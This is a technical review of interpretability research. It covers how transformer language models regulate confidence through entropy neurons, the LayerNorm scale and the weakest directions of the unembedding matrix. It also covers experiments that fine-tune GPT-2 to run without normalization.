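Researchers usually re-centre a model's weights before analysing them, which could create null directions that training did not. After folding in γ, Stolfo and colleagues remove the all-ones direction from the matrices that are applied to the hidden state and subtract the average token vector from every row of W_U. Neither step changes the model's predictions.

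They don't count the resulting null directions, but linear algebra limits how many there can be. Each of the two re-centring operations subtracts a rank-one matrix from W_U, which can bring at most one more singular value close to zero. Re-centring can therefore account for at most two of the dozen or so near-zero values in GPT-2 Small, and the rest must come from training.

The all-ones direction doesn't affect the scale, and it cannot raise ρ because Stolfo and colleagues also remove it from the neurons' output weights. But a neuron could lengthen the state along a direction that shifts all logits equally, without favouring any token. This would be a real way to control confidence, even though the direction's singular value is near zero only after centring.

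### What hedging costs and what it saves

Lower confidence can help a model because of how its loss is calculated. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. This is close to zero when p is close to one, but it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and one's logit is 6 higher than the other's. If an entropy neuron makes the scale 1.5 times as large, the gap shrinks to 4.

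| | Original scale | Scale 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 6 | 4 |
| Probability of the favourite | 99.75% | 98.2% |
| Loss if the favourite is correct | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Loss if the other token is correct | 6.00 | 4.02 |

Hedging raises the loss by 0.016 when the favourite is correct and lowers it by 1.98 when the favourite is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if the favourite is wrong more often than about once in 128 cases. Without the neuron, the model assigns a probability of 0.25%, or 1 in 400, to the favourite being wrong. If that estimate is accurate, hedging makes the predictions worse. It helps only if the model would otherwise be overconfident. When Gurnee and colleagues forced their neuron to higher values, the loss likewise fell if the model had been overconfident and rose if it had been underconfident.

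Stolfo and colleagues looked for this pattern in neuron 2378 of layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They clipped its activation, resetting it to its average only where it was higher. The neuron had slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted well, but it had prevented a much larger loss where the model confidently predicted the wrong continuation. In one passage of web text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes". The text continued differently, but the neuron was active at that point and reduced the loss. Similarly, clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 7B lowered the entropy, reduced the loss on correct predictions and increased it on incorrect ones.

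### Entropy neurons in repeated text

A model can become overconfident on repeated text because copying the earlier version usually gives the right next token, but the repetition can stop at any point. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 tokens of web text followed immediately by a second copy. In the second copy, the loss and entropy both dropped sharply, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

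They then clipped each neuron during the second copy to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. The percentage is large partly because the entropy in repeated text is already low. Clipping two of the other neurons, 584 and 2123, slightly raised the entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. A neuron called an "entropy neuron" can therefore either raise or lower the model's confidence.

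The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, 2870, was most active at the start of a repetition, where uncertainty is reasonable. If a passage has already mentioned "Mr. Smith", for instance, a second "Mr." may introduce someone else.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated sequences, activate these neurons. To switch off a head, they forced it to attend only to the first token of the text, the usual attention sink. Switching off a single induction head in layer 5 cut the activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4. Also switching off two more brought the activation close to its level in the first copy of the sequence. As controls, they switched off other heads in layers 5 and 6 that usually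 attend to the first token but don't perform induction, and this had little effect.

The activation might depend on which token the head copies, or only on the fact that it is copying. Replacing the head's output at every position with its average over the second copy removes information about the particular token but keeps anything common to all repeated text. This reduced the activation only from about 9 to about 8, which suggests that neuron 2378 responds mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating. But adding the same average output during the first copy did not activate the neuron much, so the signal from the head isn't enough by itself.

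The induction heads also seem to affect the neurons indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the heads' own outputs did not contribute strongly to the activation and often pushed it in the wrong direction. An attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed more. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these components relay the signal, but they did not establish the full circuit.

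### Confidence through visible directions

Models can also regulate confidence through directions that W_U reads clearly. Stolfo and colleagues found token-frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency in the training data. An uncertain model's predictions tend towards these frequencies, so moving the output towards them usually lowers confidence. To measure how much of a neuron's effect comes from this shift, the researchers ablated the neuron while holding the logits fixed along the frequency pattern, much as they had frozen the scale for entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the shift accounted for about 60% of the strongest neurons' effect. One token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M moves the output towards the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they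 occur.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace this pattern to a single direction in the unembedding. They fitted a vector d so that the softmax of W_U d reproduces the token frequencies, and found a good fit in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. They then measured λ, the amount of d in the normalized final state. It falls as the text gives the model more information for its predictions, and stays high if they shuffle the tokens. They argue that a component changes the model's reliance on token frequencies exactly to the extent that it writes along d, which would make token-frequency neurons one example among many. But an entropy neuron can lower λ without writing along d, because it adds length to the state in another direction and normalization then shrinks the rest of the state, including the part along d.

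### Post-training and conflicts with memory

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant, and often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons are responsible. In each model, it identifies these as the ten neurons with the lowest logit variance among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. Base and post-trained models largely shared the same ten, with very similar weights and logit variances. The study concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence, but it compares the neurons' output weights, not their activity. Post-training could change the earlier layers so that the same neurons become active on different tokens or to a different degree.

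Because induction heads drive entropy neurons, these neurons might restrain copying and so help a model resist false statements in its context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They counted "Italy" as copying from the context, "France" as relying on memory, and any other answer as neither. In each of five models, they selected a few last-layer neurons with low logit variance and high ρ, set them to their average activation, and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of the same size.

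The table gives the percentage of answers of each original type that switched to the context.

| Model | Memory to context, entropy neurons | Memory to context, random neurons | Neither to context, entropy neurons | Neither to context, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
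| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The results only partly support Tighidet and colleagues' conclusion that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context in favour of memory. In four models, ablating these neurons turned more "neither" answers into copies than random ablations did. But switches from memory to context were clearly more common than in the control only in Mistral-7B, and in three models they were rarer. The overall effect was also small, with 0.1 to 1.0% of all answers changing type. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, about 8 or 9% of the random sets changed at least as many.

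Treating these switches as an effect of confidence is also a problem. The models always answered with their top-ranked token, and a change of scale cannot alter the ranking in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, because RMSNorm has no added constant β. Every switch in those two models must therefore come from what the neurons write in directions that W_U reads. This is plausible given how the neurons were selected. Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions in the effective null space of GPT-2, where Stolfo and colleagues had counted 12, and they counted 96 in Llama-3-8B. Xu's measurements suggest that many of those 96 directions still affect the logits.

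The Llama-3-8B neurons may not be entropy neurons in the original sense. Their output weights are smaller than those of typical neurons in the layer, so the argument from weight decay doesn't apply to them. Smaller weights also mean that they need large activations to lengthen the hidden state much.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the value that replaces the activation. When Tighidet and colleagues used the average in Llama-3-8B, 0.5% of answers changed type. With the median, 0.1% did, and with a value near the top of each neuron's range, 99.5% did. In GPT-2, the figure was 0.3% with the average and 93.8% with the most common value. When nearly every answer changes, the ablation has probably disrupted the model's normal operation, and we can learn little from the result about how the model chooses between context and memory.

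## GPT-2 fine-tuned to run without normalization

Ablating a neuron removes one influence on the scale, but replacing the scale with a fixed number prevents any component from acting through it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made this replacement in GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning, and the loss changed by only about 0.05. He and four colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

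### Replacing the scale with a constant

In each LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues replace the token's own standard deviation σ with a constant $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta_i.$$

The constant is an average of σ over many tokens, fixed at the time of the replacement. This makes the normalization block linear apart from the added constant β.

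The released version of the 2024 model still contains ordinary LayerNorm code. According to the *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero, which is normally tiny, is 10¹² in this model. The variance is negligible by comparison, so the code divides every hidden state by 10⁶, and learned weights of about 10⁶ cancel the division.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time. The loss usually jumped after each replacement, so they fine-tuned the model before making the next one. They started with the inputs to the MLPs, from the first layer to the last. They then replaced the normalization on the inputs from which attention heads compute attention weights, then on the inputs from which heads copy material, and finally the normalization before W_U. In GPT-2 Small, they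 made 37 replacements between steps 20 and 104, then fine-tuned for about 200 more steps.

Each step used about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The total was roughly 160 million tokens for GPT-2 Small and 410 million for GPT-2 XL, which has twelve times as many parameters.

The method also adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\bigr],$$

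where σ is a token's scale at the final normalization and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale. The average leaves out the first token and end-of-text markers, whose hidden states are unusually long in GPT-2, but the penalty applies to them too. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

The penalty makes the replacement easier because dividing by a constant is the same as normalizing if all hidden states have the same standard deviation. The penalty fell quickly at the start of fine-tuning, so the standard deviations had begun to even out before most of the replacements took place.

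### The loss with and without normalization

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText improves a model's predictions on OpenWebText whether or not the model has normalization. Baroni and colleagues therefore also trained a control for each model size, with the same number of steps and learning rates, but with normalization and without the penalty. The table gives the average loss on OpenWebText and on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, after removing sequences from The Pile with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

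| Model | Text | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |
| Small | Filtered Pile | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | Filtered Pile | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
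| Large | Filtered Pile | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | Filtered Pile | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

On OpenWebText, every model without normalization has a lower loss than the original, but only because of the fine-tuning. Each has a higher loss than the control. A gap of 0.067 means the correct token gets about 6.5% less probability on (geometric) average, and a gap of 0.014 means about 1.4% less. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization gives a small but persistent benefit.

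On the unfiltered Pile, the gap in loss between the model without normalization and its control grows with model size, from 0.03 for Small to 0.08 for Medium and 0.13 for Large. GPT-2 XL without normalization has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for its control, but its median loss is an unremarkable 1.09.

Three of the 10,000 sequences make the average this high. One comes from a court opinion and the other two contain computer code. In each, the loss first exceeds 50 at a form feed, tab or line break that directly follows a line break, a combination missing from the fine-tuning data. Later in the sequence, the loss for a single token reaches thousands in the court opinion, hundreds of thousands in one code sequence and more than a million in the other.

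Normalization rules out losses of this size. It limits the length of the vector that W_U receives, which limits the logits, so the loss cannot exceed a bound set by the weights. With a constant divisor, a hidden state that grows a thousandfold produces logits about a thousand times as large. Computing the divisor from each hidden state therefore protects the model against rare inputs, though this protection has little effect on an average over ordinary text.

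### Confidence without a variable scale

The models without normalization were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper prints the original's error as 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The intended figure is presumably 0.019, which would mean the error nearly doubled.

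Part of the drop in entropy may come from the fine-tuning, since this comparison uses the original model and not the control. Baroni and colleagues report all three versions for GPT-2 XL, the largest model. Its entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 without normalization, so fine-tuning alone made it more confident than fine-tuning with normalization removed. Its calibration error rose without normalization, but only from 0.022 to 0.025.

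Baroni and colleagues also tested the entropy neurons, which normally lower confidence by increasing the scale. The same three neurons stood out in all versions of GPT-2 Medium for their large weights and even effect on the logits. Setting each neuron to its average activation clearly changed the loss in the original model, changed it less in the control, and did not change it in the model without normalization.

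This supports the finding by Stolfo and colleagues that such neurons work through the scale. The neurons kept their large weights after losing this function, but fine-tuning was too short for weight decay to shrink them much. At the learning rate and decay used for GPT-2 Medium, standard weight decay would have reduced a weight by no more than 0.2% after the final replacement.

The loss of these three neurons explains only part of the overconfidence. Ablating all three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by a little over 3%, whereas the model without normalization had 11.5% lower entropy. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the model without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly as much as before the ablation. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention heads and MLPs also handle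 uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

Fine-tuning had already weakened the control's entropy neurons, possibly because the unembedding's effective null space had become slightly smaller. Comparing the control with the model without normalization can therefore understate how much these neurons contributed in the original GPT-2.

### The first token

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's hidden state is normally almost ten times as long as other tokens' hidden states. Most of the growth happens in layer 3, where attention increases its length from about 500 to 3,600. In the model fine-tuned to run without normalization, its length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer.

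The original network can work with such a long vector for the first token because each component receives a normalized copy. With a constant divisor, every head and MLP would receive an input several times larger for the first token than for the others. The penalty on unequal scales also pushes the network to shorten this vector, but Baroni and colleagues saw it shorten in runs without the penalty too, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

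The first token still attracted much of the attention. Baroni and colleagues count a head as having an attention sink if the first token receives at least 30% of its attention. The proportion of such heads fell from 55.3% in the original model to 45.3% without normalization. Most sinks remained even though the first token's hidden state no longer had an unusually large norm, so a sink doesn't require a large norm. It is less clear how much of the ten-point drop comes from removing normalization, because they give no sink rate for the control.

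### The error from freezing the scale

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, contributes to a token's logit. It takes the vector c that the head added to the hidden state, divides it by the scale of the complete final state r, and multiplies the result by W_U. The scale stays frozen at its original value. A more literal measure subtracts c from the final state, recomputes the scale and compares the logits:

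$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r - c).$$

Baroni and colleagues call this the direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues use that term for an effect measured with the scale frozen, so for a neuron in the last layer, Baroni's direct effect corresponds to Stolfo's total effect.

In the earlier worked example, suppose a component wrote the third coordinate of the hidden state (2, 1, 4). W_U gives that coordinate zero weight, so direct logit attribution gives the component a contribution of zero. But the first token's logit is 0.76 with the component and would have been 1.55 without it, so the component's direct effect is −0.79.

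Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct token in 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (confidence interval 30 to 66%). It was 58% in the control and necessarily zero in the model without normalization, where the divisor does not change when c is removed.

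Freezing the scale isolates what a head contributes through the directions that W_U reads, so the 49% does not mean that analyses with a frozen scale are half wrong. The error matters when researchers treat the result as the full effect of removing the head. The figure also concerns a single logit. A change of scale can shift many logits by similar amounts, and the softmax cancels any shift they share, so the error in the probabilities could be considerably smaller.

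Removing normalization did not improve attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how the output would change if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, and researchers had suspected that normalization caused much of its error. In tests on 480 prompts, the method was about equally inaccurate in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. Other nonlinear steps in the MLPs and the attention softmax probably cause most of the error.

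### Replaceable or unused

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The experiment doesn't show this, because fine-tuning can move a function to another part of the network. A small rise in loss afterwards shows that the scale is replaceable, but the original model may still have used it. The 2026 ICLR version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm.

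A function could, for example, move to the length of the hidden state. Normalization hides this length from every component, but dividing by a constant does not. If a hidden state becomes 20% shorter without changing direction, its contribution to the logits shrinks by 20%, and the model usually becomes less confident. A network without normalization can therefore control its confidence directly by changing this length. Baroni and colleagues did not test whether their models learned to do this, and their penalty would discourage it by evening out the standard deviation of the final states.

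The models without normalization were trained with a penalty that pushed them to keep their hidden states at a similar scale, but the controls were not. Some of the gap in loss may therefore come from the penalty rather than from removing normalization. A control with both normalization and the penalty would separate the two effects.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the original models, so they depend on normalization. This doesn't show that they use information in the scale, because the failure could come from inputs of the wrong size, such as the first token's very long vector. A more informative test would keep the weights fixed and divide each token's vector by the scale of another ordinary token in the same layer. If the scale carries useful information about individual tokens, this should raise the loss even though every divisor stays in its normal range.

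### Other models and methods

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removes normalization from the same four sizes of GPT-2 with a different procedure. It phases out the LayerNorms together by gradually lowering a shared gate from one to zero. One version keeps the final normalization, so entropy neurons can still act in their usual way. Its losses were in the same range as those of the models by Baroni and colleagues, which have no normalization. A variable scale at the output therefore seems to make little difference to the average loss, although the two procedures differ in too many ways to estimate the effect precisely.

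There is little evidence that normalization can be removed from larger or newer models. In slides for ICLR in April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still list whether this works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia as an open question. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current models, and uses LayerNorm, whereas Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm.

Some newer transformers are built without normalization from the start. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) replaces each normalization with an S-shaped function applied to each coordinate separately, rather than with a constant divisor. This function still limits large values, as normalization does, so its success doesn't show that a purely linear step would be enough.

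The scale may matter more in looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) argues that LayerNorm makes the block less sensitive to changes in its input as the hidden state grows, which helps the repeated calculation settle. A constant divisor would not adjust to the hidden state, so replacing LayerNorm with one may not work in these models as it did in GPT-2, which runs each layer only once.

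## The weakest unembedding directions and the choice between likely tokens

A signal in the weakest directions of W_U might affect the prediction even if the scale stays the same, because a singular value measures a direction's effect on the logits of the whole vocabulary, while the prediction depends mainly on a few likely tokens. Xu tested this in the dark subspace, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. Changes there moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

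### Distance over the vocabulary and change in the prediction

A change to the normalized final state shifts the logit of each token t by some amount $\delta\ell_t$. The softmax cancels any shift that all tokens share, so Xu first subtracts the average shift. The logit distance D is then the sum of the squared shifts, and the prediction change K is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities p to the new probabilities p′:

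$$D = \sum_t (\delta\ell_t)^2, \qquad K = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{p'_t}.$$

K is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. For small changes it is close to the Fisher term F, which is half the variance of the logit shifts when each token counts in proportion to its probability:

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\Bigl(\delta\ell_t - \sum_s p_s\,\delta\ell_s\Bigr)^2.$$

Both D and F depend only on how the shifts differ between tokens, so one can write them as sums over pairs of tokens:

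$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<s}(\delta\ell_t - \delta\ell_s)^2, \qquad 2F = \sum_{t<s}p_t\,p_s\,(\delta\ell_t - \delta\ell_s)^2,$$

where V is the number of tokens. In Pythia-1B, W_U has 50,304 rows, which makes about 1.27 billion pairs. D gives each of them the same weight, and almost all involve at least one token that would make no sense in the context. F weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities, so only pairs of likely tokens count for much.

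Xu gives the example "She poured the milk into the", which could continue with "cup" or "glass". Suppose the model gives each a probability of one half. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. Shifting the logits of two very improbable tokens by the same amounts also gives D = 2ε², but F is nearly zero.

With ε = 0.5, for instance, D is 0.5 in both cases. In the first, the probability of "cup" rises from 50% to 73%, and K is 0.12, close to the Fisher term F of 0.125. In the second, if each token had a probability of one in a million, F would be 0.00000025. Raising the logits of "cup" and "glass" together by 0.5 also gives a D of about 0.5, but the two tokens would remain equally likely.

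### Changes of equal length

Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Xu ran each model on the first 128 tokens of each of 1,536 web documents and studied the final hidden state at the last token, from which the model predicts the next one. Xu used 512 documents to calculate an average state and the other 1,024 to measure effects.

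The singular directions of W_U, sorted from strongest to weakest, form twenty bands of equal size, and the last band is the dark subspace. In each test document, Xu replaced the state's component in one band with the average component. Replacing a component with its average leaves a constant signal unchanged, so this method cannot detect one.

For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the dark subspace, then rescaled each random change to the length of the change in the dark subspace. Rescaling matters because the final states of most models vary more in the dark subspace than in an average set of directions. In eight of the ten models, the change in the dark subspace had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes before rescaling. Cancedda had already found in LLaMA 2 that removing the dark subspace after the final layers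 raises the loss more than removing the same number of random directions, but this could have been because the removed vector was longer.

Xu also held the layer normalization scale at its original value, which rules out the mechanism of entropy neurons and leaves only the direct effect through W_U.

At equal length, the logit distance for the dark subspace was 0.09 to 0.29 times that of the random changes, but K was 3.5 times as large in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times as large in Qwen3-1.7B. In a variant that does not subtract the average token vector from W_U, K was 3.9 to 11.2 times as large across the ten models.

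Replacing the component in the dark subspace raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability fell by 16 to 71%. The replacement changed the model's top-ranked token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

The results behind these averages varied widely between documents. Replacing the dark component produced a larger K than random changes of the same length in only 47 to 68% of documents. In the median document, it raised the loss by about as much as the random changes did, with a difference between −0.13 and 0.02 nats depending on the model. It did far more damage in a minority of documents, and the tenth with the largest excess loss accounted for 63 to 115% of the total excess. The figure can exceed 100% because the random changes did more harm in the other documents taken together.

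### The consequence spectrum

To compare the twenty bands, Xu divides F by D for each band, then divides that ratio by the one for random changes. Xu calls the results the consequence spectrum. A value of one means that, for a given logit distance, changes in the band affect the prediction as much as random changes do.

The singular values largely drop out of this measure. As in the decomposition of W_U above, a step of length ε along the direction $v_i$ shifts the logits by the pattern $a_i$, multiplied by ε and the singular value $\sigma_i$. Therefore

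$$D = \varepsilon^2\sigma_i^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i), \qquad \frac{F}{D} = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(a_i),$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability. A small $\sigma_i$ reduces F and D equally. The ratio is high only if the likely tokens have different values in the pattern $a_i$.

In most bands, the consequence spectrum stayed within about a factor of two of the random value. It rose steeply over the last few bands and was highest in the dark subspace in every model, at roughly 12 to 38 times the random value. Xu found that the large variation of the final states in the dark subspace doesn't explain this, because a subspace of the same size along the directions in which the states vary most had a value of only 0.4 to 2.5.

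The strongest directions usually matter at least as much to the loss as the weakest. In nine of the ten models, replacing the component in the strongest band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as replacing the component in the dark subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 0.60 nats for the strongest band and 0.79 for the dark subspace. For changes of a fixed length, F is above the random value at both ends of the spectrum and lowest in the middle. The strongest directions change the prediction by moving the logits a long way. The weakest directions move the logits much less, but they mainly affect tokens the model was likely to choose.

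Both the weights and the hidden states contribute to this effect. A random step within the dark subspace changes the prediction more, on average, than a step of the same length in a random direction of the whole space. The components that Xu replaced also tended to lie along the more sensitive directions within the dark subspace.

### Which tokens the dark subspace separates

Xu's explanation is that likely tokens differ from one another along the weakest directions, although the vocabulary as a whole varies little there. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the rows of W_U for the two most probable tokens in a document. A change δu to the normalized state alters the log-odds between them by $(w_1 - w_2)^\top \delta u$, so a band can influence this choice only as far as $w_1 - w_2$ has a component in it. Xu measures the band's share of the squared length of that difference,

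$$s_b = \frac{\|P_b(w_1 - w_2)\|^2}{\|w_1 - w_2\|^2},$$

where $P_b$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in band b.

The dark subspace's expected share is 5% for a random direction. For two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, it is only about 2%, because the subspace's singular values are small. For the two most likely tokens, it was several times 5%, for example 18 to 28% at the 8th and 32nd tokens of web documents.

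Much of this does not depend on the particular context. The model rarely predicts most tokens in its vocabulary, and these rare tokens largely determine the singular values. When Xu drew pairs of tokens according to how often the model predicts them, the dark subspace's share was 7.2 to 10.8 times that for pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary. The share for the actual leading candidates was 1.29 to 1.59 times that for the frequency-weighted pairs. The dark subspace thus mainly separates common tokens from one another, and separates the candidates for a given context slightly better than other common tokens.

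As this account predicts, the damage was greatest in documents where the dark subspace contributed a larger share of the difference between the leading candidate tokens. Xu sorted the documents into tenths by this share. Changing the dark subspace raised the loss more than random changes did only in groups with a higher share, and not in those where the share averaged below 5%.

The dark subspace affects both the choice between two leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", and how much probability the two have together. Xu took the amount by which K exceeded its value under random changes and divided it into probability that moved within the leading pair, between the pair and all other tokens, and among the other tokens. Movement within the pair made up 27 to 51% of this excess, and movement between the pair and the other tokens made up 44 to 64%. In eight of the ten models, when the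 replacement displaced the top token, the runner-up took its place less often than under random changes.

Xu then exchanged dark components between documents, so that each document received the component of another whose top token was the first document's runner-up. If the model preferred "cup" in the first document and "glass" in the second, the exchange should make "glass" more likely in the first. In nine models, the exchange closed a median of 15 to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds, beyond what random exchanges of the same length achieved. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13%, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

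The exchange changed the odds no more than expected from the dark subspace's share of the difference between the two token vectors. This gives no reason to think that models store a special signal there for choosing between candidates. The dark component contributes to the logits through W_U in the normal way.

Xu also varied the softmax temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens, so the weights in F become more like the equal weights in D. If the excess K comes from a few likely tokens, the excess should disappear at high temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, K for the dark subspace was 3.6 to 10.4 times that of random changes. At a temperature of 8, K fell to 0.09 to 0.30 times that of random changes, almost exactly the ratio of the logit distances. This is strong evidence for Xu's account, because the hidden state and the changes to it were the same at every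 temperature.

The same pattern appears across documents at the normal temperature. In the seven Pythia models, the excess loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the third of documents where the model was most certain, and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the third where it was least certain.

### Shrinking the unembedding

Engineers can store a large matrix in less memory by dropping the directions with the smallest singular values, which minimizes the squared error in its entries. Xu tested this on W_U by dropping 5, 10 or 20% of the directions without retraining the model. Xu added the average contribution of the dropped directions back to the logits as a constant to avoid an unnecessary loss.

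At all three truncation sizes, dropping the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than dropping random directions in every model, although it changed the logits less in almost every model. With 20% of the directions dropped, the loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats higher than with random truncation.

Xu then ranked the same directions by how much removing them would change the prediction, using the average Fisher term over the 512 calibration documents. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised the loss less than random truncation did, by a margin of 0.07 to 0.28 nats. At most 27% of the removed directions were also among those with the smallest singular values.

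A third method disregards which tokens are likely and removes the directions whose removal causes the smallest error in the logits on real text. It therefore accounts for both how strongly W_U amplifies a direction and how much the hidden states vary along it. At 20%, it raised the loss less than the Fisher ranking in nine of the ten models. Part of the problem with ranking by singular value is therefore that it ignores the hidden states, which in most models vary a great deal in the dark subspace. Random truncation removes the same number of directions but often a shorter part of the state, so this experiment is weaker evidence about likely tokens than the comparison at equal length.

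The matrices inside the network may also store learned information in their weakest directions. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow compared the singular values of weight matrices in pretrained transformers with those expected of random matrices. They found clear departures among both the smallest and largest singular values, and interpret these as signs of learning. Where these departures occurred, the singular directions also overlapped considerably with the main directions in which the network's activations vary.

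### Other texts and altered states

Xu repeated the main comparison at earlier positions in the web documents, on computer code and in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The consequence spectrum was highest in the dark subspace in all 56 combinations of model, text and position. The comparison at equal length failed only for Qwen3-8B at the 8th token of code. When the scale was recomputed after the change, the ratio of K to its random value was only 1.00 to 1.21 times what it had been with the scale frozen, so most of the effect comes directly through W_U.

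The models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and the texts are at most 128 tokens long. The instruction-tuned models were run only on web text, without the chat format people normally use with them. It is an open question whether the dark subspace separates likely tokens equally well in much larger models or after a long conversation.

The experiments also cover only the final hidden state. The same replacement might have different effects at an earlier layer, where attention heads and MLPs may read the dark subspace too.

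Another concern is that the altered states may never occur naturally. Replacing one component with its average leaves the rest of the state unchanged, and the average may not fit with the rest. For instance, if the dark component usually cancels part of what other directions add to a token's logit, replacing it would leave that part uncancelled. Some of the damage could then come from the mismatch rather than from the loss of information. However, the random changes also create unnatural states, and the dark subspace still had the larger effect on the loss when Xu used a component from another document instead of an average. This weakens the objection without removing it, since a component from another document may not fit either.

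### When the null space is really null

Xu's results don't show that GPT-2's effective null space influences the choice between tokens, because GPT-2 is not among the ten models Xu studied. Eight of those ten also have no near-zero singular values like those of GPT-2's last dozen directions.

The consequence spectrum could be misleading here because the singular value cancels from F/D. A direction with a near-zero singular value can have a very high F/D but no noticeable effect on the prediction, because its total effect includes a factor of $\sigma_i^2$.

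One can put a limit on this effect. If the largest and smallest logit shifts differ by R, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) implies that K is at most R²/8. R² cannot exceed 2D, so

$$K \le \frac{R^2}{8} \le \frac{D}{4}.$$

When the probability of "cup" changes from 50% to 73%, K is 0.12, close to the limit D/4, which is 0.125. Whatever the probabilities are, very small changes to the logits can change the prediction only slightly.

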